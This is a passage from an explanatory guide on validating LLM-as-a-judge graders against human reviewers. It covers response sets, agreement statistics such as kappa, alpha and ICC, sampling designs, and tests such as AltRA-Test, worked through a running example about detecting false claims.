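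These differences could change which judge ranked best. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one measure of how closely a judge's spread of answers matches people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. On another task, though, the judge with the best score on the usual agreement measure was the right choice.

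The experiment's main weakness is that it simulated the human response sets. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what else people would have accepted, based on the range they had measured in the judges. People may resolve ambiguity less erratically than the judge models, in which case the loss would be smaller. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of answers instead of the majority label, came close to the response-set measures until the assumed human figure reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The experiment shows that relying on forced choices can lead evaluators to select a poor judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

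Guerdan and colleagues first recommend removing the ambiguity from the question. If the options are "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the rubric tells reviewers to choose "maybe" whenever both other answers are reasonable, a single choice carries the same information as a response set. Where that is impractical, the evaluator should collect response sets. An evaluator who already has forced-choice data can collect both kinds of answer on about 100 items and use them to estimate F. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

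Response sets need not take much longer to collect. The code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* suggests that they may even save effort on simple yes-or-no questions, because reviewers don't have to decide close calls. They may take longer when there are many options, and the repository notes that this needs more research. It also reports that response sets collected in haste can still be used to rank judges reliably, because reviewers' mistakes affect every judge's score alike, but that measuring a judge's absolute performance requires careful reviewers.

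The company could ask reviewers to mark every reasonable label and then pick the best one, which yields both kinds of data in one pass. It could also include a few outputs with only one defensible label to identify reviewers who mark both labels to save effort.

### More outputs or more reviewers

An evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between labelling many outputs once and labelling fewer outputs several times. Two variances determine how precisely the average is known. The between-item variance measures how much outputs differ in the share of reviewers who would flag them. The within-item variance measures how much reviewers differ on the same output. If these are 0.10 and 0.08, and k reviewers label each of n outputs, then

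standard error = √(0.10 / n + 0.08 / (nk)).

With 600 ratings in total, nk is fixed, and so is the second term. Only rating more outputs reduces the first term, so one rating per output always gives the most precise average.

| Use of 600 ratings | Standard error of the average | Evidence about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 600 outputs, one rating each | 0.017 | None |
| 300 outputs, two ratings each | 0.022 | How often two reviewers disagree |
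| 200 outputs, three ratings each | 0.025 | The same, plus a rough split for each output |
| 450 outputs once and 50 outputs three times | 0.019 | An estimate from 50 outputs |

With three ratings per output, an evaluator would need about 1,270 ratings to match the precision of the first design. The mixed design in the last row is a good compromise when the evaluator mainly wants an error rate but also needs to know whether reviewers disagree, though 50 outputs give only a rough answer about disagreement.

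Three reviewers are too few to show how divided people are on an output. If 30% of the population would disagree with the majority, three randomly chosen reviewers will still all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and five will all agree 17% of the time. The minority view will win a majority vote 22% of the time with three reviewers and 16% with five. Even with 100 reviewers, the 95% margin of error on that 30% is about plus or minus nine points. Divided items can be common. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, about a quarter of the conversations received between 15 and 25 votes each for "safe" and "unsafe", a split that the usual three to five reviewers could easily miss.

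Research seems to conflict on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often repeated studies would rank systems in the same order. It found that rating a set of documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that for a fixed total number of responses, as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results.

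Homan and colleagues simulated the comparison because no existing dataset was large enough. They fitted distributions to real human ratings, such as those for 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They then generated responses for an ideal model that followed the human distribution and for a second model with added error. They tested whether an evaluator with a given number of items and responses could detect that the ideal model was better.

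The two results mostly concern different questions. A ranking by average quality needs a precise average, which, by the formula above, is better achieved with more items. One of the main measures in the simulations instead compares each model with the average human rating of each item, so noise in those averages can hide the difference between models. The simulation also increased the number of model responses along with the number of human ratings, so more human ratings alone may help less than the headline result suggests. Five ratings per item cannot reveal the shape of that item's distribution, so Homan and colleagues had to assume one.

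They also treated reviewers as anonymous, although a strict reviewer will be strict on many items. A later study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), included such habits in its simulation. On DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of reviewers per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure when the simulation tracked individuals across items. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of reviewers handled separate batches. These numbers suit research on the spread of opinion rather than questions of fact.

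### Labelling independently, repeating items and then discussing

Reviewers should label outputs without seeing one another's labels or the automated grader's. Suppose two reviewers would disagree on 16% of outputs if they worked separately, but the second sees the first's label and switches to it in half of those cases. Measured disagreement falls to 8%, although neither reviewer's first impression has changed. Showing reviewers the automated grader's labels would inflate the grader's measured agreement with people in the same way.

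The company should also mix the assignments instead of giving one team all the coding answers from March and another all those from April. With separate batches, a difference in flag rates could come from stricter reviewers or from worse outputs. The multi-level study found that isolated batches increase the overall variance, so reaching the same statistical certainty takes more ratings.

Some outputs should go back to the same reviewer after a few weeks, mixed in with new ones so that the reviewer finds it hard to remember the earlier answer. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* includes this kind of check, comparing the earlier and later answers of 19 reviewers who took part in two phases of the work.

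Repeats let the evaluator divide the within-item variance into slips and stable differences between reviewers. For yes-or-no labels, the variance is half the rate at which two labels disagree, so a within-item variance of 0.08 means that two reviewers disagree on 16% of outputs. If the same reviewer changes their own label on 6% of repeats, slips account for 0.03 of the variance and stable differences account for the other 0.05. The calculation assumes that reviewers have forgotten their first label. If they remember it, they will repeat it and the evaluator will underestimate slips. At this rate, a reviewer with 30 repeats would change only about two labels, so the estimate should pool all reviewers.

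Reviewers should discuss outputs only after labelling them independently. Discussion helps them find misread outputs and gaps in the rubric, but people also defer to colleagues who are confident or more senior. The company should therefore save the independent labels before the discussion and record any changes separately, with the reason for each. Agreement figures should use the independent labels, because agreement after a discussion partly reflects how hard the group tried to agree. If a discussion leads to a new rule, reviewers need to relabel every output the rule affects, including those they had already agreed on.

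## Measuring how far graders agree

An evaluator can measure how often two sets of labels for the same outputs match. The labels may come from two reviewers, an automated grader and a reviewer, or one grader on two occasions. Graders who labelled at random would still match some of the time, so the match rate alone overstates agreement.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

In the running example, the automated grader and the human reviewers have both labelled the 300 outputs in the calibration set:

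| | Reference: false claim | Reference: no false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: false claim | 47 | 27 | 74 |
| Grader: no false claim | 18 | 208 | 226 |
| Total | 65 | 235 | 300 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the labels match, which is (47 + 208) / 300 = 0.85.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares this figure with chance agreement. Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each labelled independently at its usual rate. The grader flags 24.7% of outputs and the reviewers flag 21.7%, so by chance both would flag 5.3% of outputs (0.247 × 0.217) and both would pass 59.0% (0.753 × 0.783). These add up to 0.644. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement,

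κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.58.

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Kappa here is 0.58, meaning the two graders achieved 58% of the agreement possible beyond chance. With 300 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.69.

Chance agreement is only a baseline, so a value of 0.644 doesn't mean that anyone guessed on 64% of the outputs. The baseline matters most when one label dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two graders who assigned labels independently at that rate would agree 90.5% of the time, so 90% observed agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

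### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Basic kappa compares two graders and treats every mismatch alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, allows for missing labels, and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between labels of the same output and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The evaluator chooses how to measure the disagreement between two labels. For named categories it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores it is usually the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. For ranked labels it depends on how many of the collected labels lie between the two.

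In the running example, D_o is 0.15 and D_e is 0.357, so alpha is also 0.58. Alpha and kappa differ more when graders use the labels at different rates. Suppose one reviewer flags 60 of 100 outputs, another flags 30, and they agree on 60 outputs. Kappa is then 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. The baseline for kappa uses each reviewer's own flag rate, while the baseline for alpha pools all the labels, so a difference in strictness lowers kappa less than alpha. Alpha is therefore the better choice when reviewers are supposed to be interchangeable.

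The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = σ²_output / (σ²_output + σ²_grader + σ²_residual).

Here σ²_grader is the variance from some graders being stricter than others, and σ²_residual is the remaining variance. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prefer the intraclass correlation to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which ignores differences in strictness. If a person scores four answers 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a grader scores them 40, 60, 80 and 100, the Pearson correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.77.

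A second version applies to the average score of a panel of k graders. It divides both σ²_grader and σ²_residual by k, so it is higher than the single-grader version unless agreement is perfect or absent. A reported value is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which version it is.

| Measure | Data it suits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels from a fixed set of categories | Includes agreement by chance |
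| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, named categories | Partly excuses different flag rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, gaps in the data, categories, ranks or scores | Depends on the chosen measure of disagreement |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from the same set of graders | Depends on how much the outputs differ |

### When one label is rare

Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how well the grader works. Suppose a grader labels 85% of bad outputs and 85% of good outputs correctly, and an evaluator tests it on two sets of 300 outputs with an error-free reference:

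| | 140 bad outputs | 20 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 119 | 17 |
| Flagged by the grader only | 24 | 42 |
| Flagged by the reference only | 21 | 3 |
| Flagged by neither | 136 | 238 |
| Agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The grader makes 45 errors on each set, yet kappa is almost twice as high on the first. When nearly all outputs are good, two graders who rarely flag anything will often agree by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, so the same 45 errors lower it more when chance agreement is high.

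The lower kappa does reflect a practical problem. The grader's precision falls from 0.83 to 0.29, so most of its flags in the second set are wrong. But its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85 in each set, so an evaluator who compared the two kappas would be wrong to conclude that the grader had become worse. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa lets readers see why kappa fell and calculate sensitivity and specificity, as the next section does.

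### What counts as good agreement

Evaluators often describe a kappa with a word such as "substantial". The best-known scale comes from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". They based these boundaries on personal opinion and gave no evidence for them. On the statistician Joseph Fleiss's scale, values from 0.40 to 0.75 are "fair to good". Social scientists who use alpha commonly rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667. The running example's 0.58 is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, "fair to good" on Fleiss's, and too low to use under the convention for alpha.

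Fixed cut-offs also don't adjust for the number of possible labels. If two graders are each right 85% of the time, make independent errors, and choose between equally common labels, their kappa is 0.49 with two labels and 0.69 with ten. That moves their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial", although their accuracy is the same.

A more useful standard is the agreement between two careful reviewers on the same outputs. If the company's reviewers reach a kappa of 0.60 with each other, a grader that reaches 0.58 with them is doing about as well as another reviewer. If the reviewers reach 0.90 with each other, a grader at 0.58 is much worse than a person. The company also has to consider how much harm a wrong label could do, which may be greater for medical advice than for a support reply.

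### Agreement and kappa for 21 LLM judges

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the chatbot answer that people preferred, JudgeBench tests whether it picks the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench tests whether it picks the answer the dataset lists as better. The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where possible, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

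On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 84.8% of comparisons and had a kappa of 0.489. The gap between the two measures averaged 38.6 percentage points. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They describe the benchmark's three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) as balanced, which puts chance agreement at about one third.

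That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. With chance agreement of one third, an agreement of 0.83 gives a kappa of (0.83 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.75, not 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.67, which means the judge and the people would both have to give one particular label about 80% of the time. Balanced labels also make chance agreement as low as possible when two graders have the same label rates, whereas the paper claims they raise it.

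A more likely explanation is that the two measures cover different comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The paper states this restriction only for agreement and describes kappa as comparing the judge with the set of human labels, so kappa probably includes the ties.

Including ties lowers agreement considerably because LLM judges rarely declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties and was very poor at identifying the ones people called ties. Suppose people call 20% of comparisons ties and split the rest equally between A and B. If a judge never declares a tie, picks A and B equally often, and matches people on 85% of the comparisons they didn't call ties, it agrees with them on 68% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is then 0.40 and kappa is 0.47, close to the published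 values.

Older results on the same benchmark support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues reported GPT-4's agreement with people both ways:

| Comparisons counted | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| With ties | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The kappas in this table are calculated from the published agreement and chance figures. The agreement in the first row is 36 points higher than the kappa in the second, close to the 38.6-point gap that Norman and colleagues reported. Within either row, the gap is only 15 to 17 points. Chance agreement therefore probably accounts for less than half of the reported gap, and the rest comes from counting ties in one measure and not the other.

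RewardBench provides a further check because each item has one better answer and no human ties. The answers were in random order, so chance agreement should be about 0.50. At that level, Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 0.943 would give a kappa of 0.886, close to the reported 0.879. The ordinary correction for chance therefore explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on this benchmark.

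The kappas near 0.48 may still be accurate for MT-Bench with ties included, but they don't show that the judges are poor substitutes for people. Two people agreed on 63% of comparisons in the same setting, a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. The recommendation to report a chance-corrected measure is still sound if the measure covers the same items as the agreement figure beside it.

A similar mismatch may affect a comparison in Haldar and Hockenmaier, who report an accuracy of 0.827 between people on MT-Bench but an alpha of 0.478. They attribute the difference to chance, but they measured accuracy against the majority human label, and 599 of their 761 comparisons had only two human labels. If each person's own vote counted towards the majority, one person in every pair that disagreed would still match it. Two people who agreed on 65% of comparisons would then appear to be 82.5%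 accurate.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The choice of benchmark also affects which judge looks best. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa on each benchmark, and for 11 of them the best and worst ranks were at least four places apart. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

Some of this movement is probably noise. The 21 judges' MT-Bench kappas were within 0.135 of one another, so neighbouring judges were less than 0.01 apart on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of a single kappa is around 0.015, although the judges' scores on shared items will tend to vary together. The middle of the MT-Bench ranking is therefore weak evidence of which judge is better.

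Llama 3.3 70B's fall is too large to dismiss in this way. On JudgeBench its kappa was 0.283, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it matched the correct label only 66% of the time. On MT-Bench its kappa was just 0.024 below Claude Opus 4.6's. A judge can apparently predict which answer people will like without being able to identify the correct one. The company in the running example wants to find false claims, so a good result on a preference benchmark would be weak evidence that a judge suits its purpose.

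### A grader's agreement with itself

Alpha can also measure a grader's test–retest reliability, with each run treated as a separate grader.

Low self-agreement limits how well a grader can agree with anyone else. If two runs give opposite yes-or-no labels to an output, only one of them can match a fixed reference. If a grader's two runs differ on 16% of outputs, their average agreement with any fixed reference therefore cannot exceed 92%.

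Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each, using the models' recommended settings, which include some randomness in word choice. The judges classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their sources in one test and compared MT-Bench conversations in the other.

| Judge | Alpha across runs, summaries | Alpha across runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
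| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. But on the summaries, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) hardly changed from run to run, averaging 79.4% with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. The test had over 5,000 summaries, so label changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. Individual labels can therefore be unreliable even when the overall score is steady, which matters if the company wants to block particular outputs.

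Taking the majority label from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. There is only weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's other conclusion, that removing the randomness hurts performance. Accuracy without randomness was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, at most about one standard deviation for each of the three models. Removing randomness mainly loses the gain from voting, since every run then returns much the same label.

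Settings strongly affect these figures. With randomness set to its minimum, Norman and colleagues found a test–retest reliability of 0.954 on MT-Bench for Llama 3.3 70B. The other study found 0.27 for the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. The model versions and prompts also differed, so randomness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a test–retest figure is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

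When the two answers swapped places, the judge Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Its JudgeBench verdicts were still highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.979, but their kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend at least three repeated runs and a separate test with the order reversed.

### The effect of the grading scale

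For numerical scores, agreement can also depend on the range of the scale. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so they did not have to round on the shorter ones. The researchers compared the average human score for each item with the average model score.

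| Items | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 | Average gap on 0–5, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.111 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.102 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.100 |
| MT-Bench (quality of chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.085 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall, but its lead over the 0–100 scale was only 0.013. With 150 items, the 95% margin of error on a coefficient of 0.85 is roughly 0.04 to 0.05. The comparison between scales is more precise than that margin suggests because every scale was used on the same items, but a difference of 0.013 is too small to support a general rule. The 0–10 scale had the lowest agreement overall but the highest on MT-Bench, where each figure is based on only 25 items.

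The differences between benchmarks are much larger than those between scales, partly because some benchmarks had more varied items than others. On the 0–5 scale, people and models were closest on MT-Bench, with an average gap of 8.5% of the range, yet MT-Bench had the lowest intraclass correlation in the table. When all the answers are of similar quality, even small differences between graders are large compared with the differences between answers, which lowers the correlation. Kappa falls for much the same reason when nearly all outputs deserve the same label. Pooling very different tasks raises the correlation, which helps explain how the overall figure can reach 0.853 when two of these benchmarks are below 0.60.

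Panel size can similarly distort comparisons of agreement. On MT-Bench, the intraclass correlation was 0.899 for the 12 people and 0.632 for the six models. If these figures describe the panels' average scores, as the paper's wording suggests, the human figure is higher partly because the panel was larger. On that reading, the values for a single grader are about 0.43 for people and 0.22 for models. People still agreed with one another more than the models did, but one person's score was far less reliable than 0.899 suggests.

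The same model also scored items inconsistently across scales. After converting the scores to a common range, Li and colleagues found that a model's scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of 0.74 for MT-Bench answers, compared with 0.96 for moral-choice questions. Some of this inconsistency would probably have appeared even on a single scale, because the models ran with fairly high randomness. If the company decides to score how serious each false claim is, it should test the candidate scales on its own outputs, with repeated runs on each scale. It should then keep the same scale throughout, because multiplying old 0–5 scores by 20 may not give the scores that the grader would have assigned from 0 to 100.

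## Testing an automated grader against human reviewers

To validate its grader, the company in the running example has to measure against human labels both how often the grader misses false claims and how often it flags sound outputs. A kappa of 0.58 doesn't show which mistake the grader tends to make. The difference matters because a missed dosage error may reach a patient, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

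### The procedure

The company first freezes the grader version. It then draws the calibration set at random from the outputs it wants to grade, here sampling each category separately. Public benchmark items or last year's outputs are a poor substitute, because a grader may catch one model's mistakes but miss another's. Reviewers label the set without seeing the grader's labels.

The company then tabulates the errors and reads every disagreement. The grader and reviewers disagree on 45 of the 300 calibration outputs, 27 flagged only by the grader and 18 only by the reviewers. Somebody who doesn't know which label came from the grader decides, for each disagreement, which label is wrong or whether the rubric allows both. Where the rubric allows both, it needs a clearer rule. If the grader keeps missing the same sort of claim, its prompt may need an example.

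Rechecking only the disagreements makes the grader look better than it is. Suppose the reviewers turn out to have been wrong on 10 of the 45 disagreements. Correcting those labels raises agreement from 85% to 88%, but any mistakes that the grader and the reviewers share remain uncorrected among the other 255 outputs. The company should also recheck a random sample of those 255.

Finally, the company tests the revised grader on fresh outputs, because a prompt written to fix 45 known mistakes will do well on those 45 even if it is no better elsewhere. Trying many prompts on the same outputs and keeping the best one also inflates the measured agreement. If ten prompts each had a true agreement rate of 85% and made independent errors, the best of them would typically score about 90% on 100 outputs by luck. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

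### Error rates from the calibration set

In the previous section's table of calibration outputs, the grader flagged 47 of the 65 outputs with false claims, passed 208 of the other 235 and raised 74 flags in all. Measured against the reference labels, therefore:

- sensitivity = 47 / 65 = 0.72
- specificity = 208 / 235 = 0.89
- precision = 47 / 74 = 0.64

The grader misses more than a quarter of the false claims, and more than a third of its flags are wrong. The 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.82 for sensitivity and from 0.84 to 0.92 for specificity. The sensitivity estimate is less certain because it comes from only 65 outputs with false claims. Halving the width of its interval would take about 260 such outputs, which would require a random sample of about 1,200. These figures give the three categories equal weight, and the next section separates them.

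One useful check is to count how often the grader uses each label, which requires no human labels. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had several models sort 900 chatbot responses to harmful requests into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference grader, also a language model, on 78% of the responses. But it never used the label "compliance", which the reference grader gave to 128 responses. Refusals made up 71.6% of the reference labels, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would have scored almost as well.

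### Sampling both flagged and unflagged outputs

Sending reviewers only the flagged outputs saves time and is enough to measure the grader's precision, but not its sensitivity or the total number of false claims, because both depend on the false claims the grader missed. In the running example, reviewers would see the 47 correct flags and 27 false alarms but none of the 18 missed false claims.

Reviewers can still examine a larger share of the flagged outputs, where false claims are concentrated, if the evaluator corrects for it afterwards. Each reviewed output then counts as many times as there are outputs in its group for every one reviewed. Suppose another grader flags 1,000 of 5,000 outputs, and reviewers examine 200 from each group:

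| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each reviewed output | 5 | 20 |
| False claims found | 128 | 12 |
| Estimated false claims in the group | 640 | 240 |

The estimated sensitivity is 640 / 880, or 0.73. Without the weights it would be 128 / 140, or 0.91, because every miss is an unflagged output and the sample contains far too few of those. Omitting the weights would lower specificity from 0.91 to 0.72. Precision is 0.64 either way because it is calculated only from flagged outputs.

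The weights also magnify chance variation. The reviewers found 12 misses, each of which represents 20, and the uncertainty in that count means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.82. When Bin Safi had people label samples from two sets of responses and reweighted the results, 99 labelled responses from one set carried as much information as 59 drawn at random, and 89 from the other as much as 33. An evaluator who mainly wants to know about misses should therefore have reviewers spend more of their time on unflagged outputs.

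### Comparing the grader with another reviewer

The grader's sensitivity of 0.72 may be no worse than a second reviewer's would be against the same reference labels. To find out, the company needs several reviewers to label the same outputs. It can then compare the average agreement between two reviewers with the average agreement between the grader and one reviewer.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians as a grader for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations. The grader decides whether a reply meets criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", each of which combines precision and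 sensitivity. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

The range of 55% to 75% is probably too low to be plain percent agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases in the same data. Most cases had only two physicians, so two physicians gave the same label about 78% of the time. A measure such as macro F1 would produce lower figures. GPT-4.1 can match another physician on that measure and still often be wrong, because physicians' own scores on it are modest.

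Clearer cases with more context might raise that standard. The odds that reviewers disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself was unsettled. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest had no identifiable cause.

The gap is larger on *GDPval*, a second OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's work with a human expert's, taking over an hour per comparison. A verdict scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the expert's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement was 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between an automated grader based on GPT-5 and the professionals, and 70.8% among the professionals themselves.

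A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on the agreement measure used by Patwardhan and colleagues. The professionals scored 20.8 points above 50% and the automated grader 15.7, about three quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below human agreement. The average leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not assess reliably because, for example, it had no internet access and could run only Python.

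The grader agreed less with professionals on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favors output like its own. The professionals also agreed less with each other about capable models, whose work is harder to tell from an expert's. A test on older models may therefore overstate how well people or graders will agree about newer ones. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental aid and still recommends using human experts for grading.

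### The alternative annotator test

Sampling error can easily account for a gap of a few points between two agreement figures. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human reviewer. The test needs at least three reviewers, and the paper suggests having them label 50 to 100 items.

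1. Set one reviewer aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining reviewers who match the model's label and the share who match the absent reviewer's label.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the absent reviewer, and how often the reviewer does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the reviewer's figure because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
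4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the reduced human figure.
5. Repeat for every reviewer, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

With three reviewers and yes-or-no labels, the model does better than a reviewer only when that reviewer disagrees with the other two and the model agrees with them. The reviewer does better only when all three reviewers agree and the model disagrees. Suppose that on 100 outputs the model disagrees with all three reviewers 8 times, and each reviewer disagrees with both the other two and the model 4 times. The model then does at least as well as each reviewer on 92% of outputs, while each reviewer does at least as well as the model on 96%.

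The model wins against all three reviewers with an allowance of 0.2 but against none with an allowance of 0.1, because each p-value is then 0.043 and the correction here requires about 0.027. Since the result depends on the allowance, the company should choose the allowance before seeing the data.

The larger allowance can also pass a useless grader when one label is rare. Suppose three clinicians agree on all 100 medical answers and find false claims in 12. A grader that never flags anything disagrees with them on only those 12. This 12-point gap is significantly less than the 20 points allowed, so the grader passes with a sensitivity of zero. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. The company should either use that version or add a minimum sensitivity to the original test.

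In the paper's experiments, nine of the ten datasets had at least one of six models pass with some form of prompting. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, but the results still show how much a pass depends on the human reviewers. On a task with 16 possible relations between two words, crowd workers agreed with one another only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority label on just 38% of items. On MT-Bench it matched the majority on 68% of items but failed, partly because the test had few items and the human standard was stricter.

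### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires the same reviewers to label all the items, which large projects often can't arrange. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, including the three researchers behind the earlier test, published AltRA-Test to remove this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but any reviewers can provide them.

The test draws a random sample of items with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. For each item it draws three human labels to form a human panel. It then makes a mixed panel by replacing one of the three with the model's label. The next step is to calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels and add an allowance to the mixed panel's figure:

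allowance = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

If human alpha is 0.60, the allowance is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56. The procedure repeats this comparison several hundred times with new samples, and the model passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the comparisons.

This design rejects a grader that never flags anything. When the three clinicians agree on every answer, human alpha is 1 and the allowance is zero. Replacing one clinician with the grader lowers alpha to about 0.46, so the grader fails.

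In simulations with known answers, AltRA-Test with 100 items accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It accepted more of the better models than the earlier test did at the same rate of wrong acceptances. On one real image dataset that also had known answers, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

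Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. The number rose to 95 when each model could use its best prompt, but some of that rise may be luck, since trying up to five prompts gives a model up to five chances to pass. Success depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on a dataset of restaurant reviews and none passing on one that measured persuasion.

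A pass means the model preserves the agreement among the people who labelled the data. If they all make the same mistake and the model makes it too, the test can't detect it. The allowance grows as human agreement falls. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha was below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

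Pooling reviewers can also hide a group with different views. On the DICES safety conversations, four models passed the test with labels from the whole pool. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups when each was tested separately, and the other three failed among Latinx reviewers. Agreement among the pooled reviewers was low (alpha 0.20), so these results need confirmation on other data.

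### Error rates of four graders on the same responses

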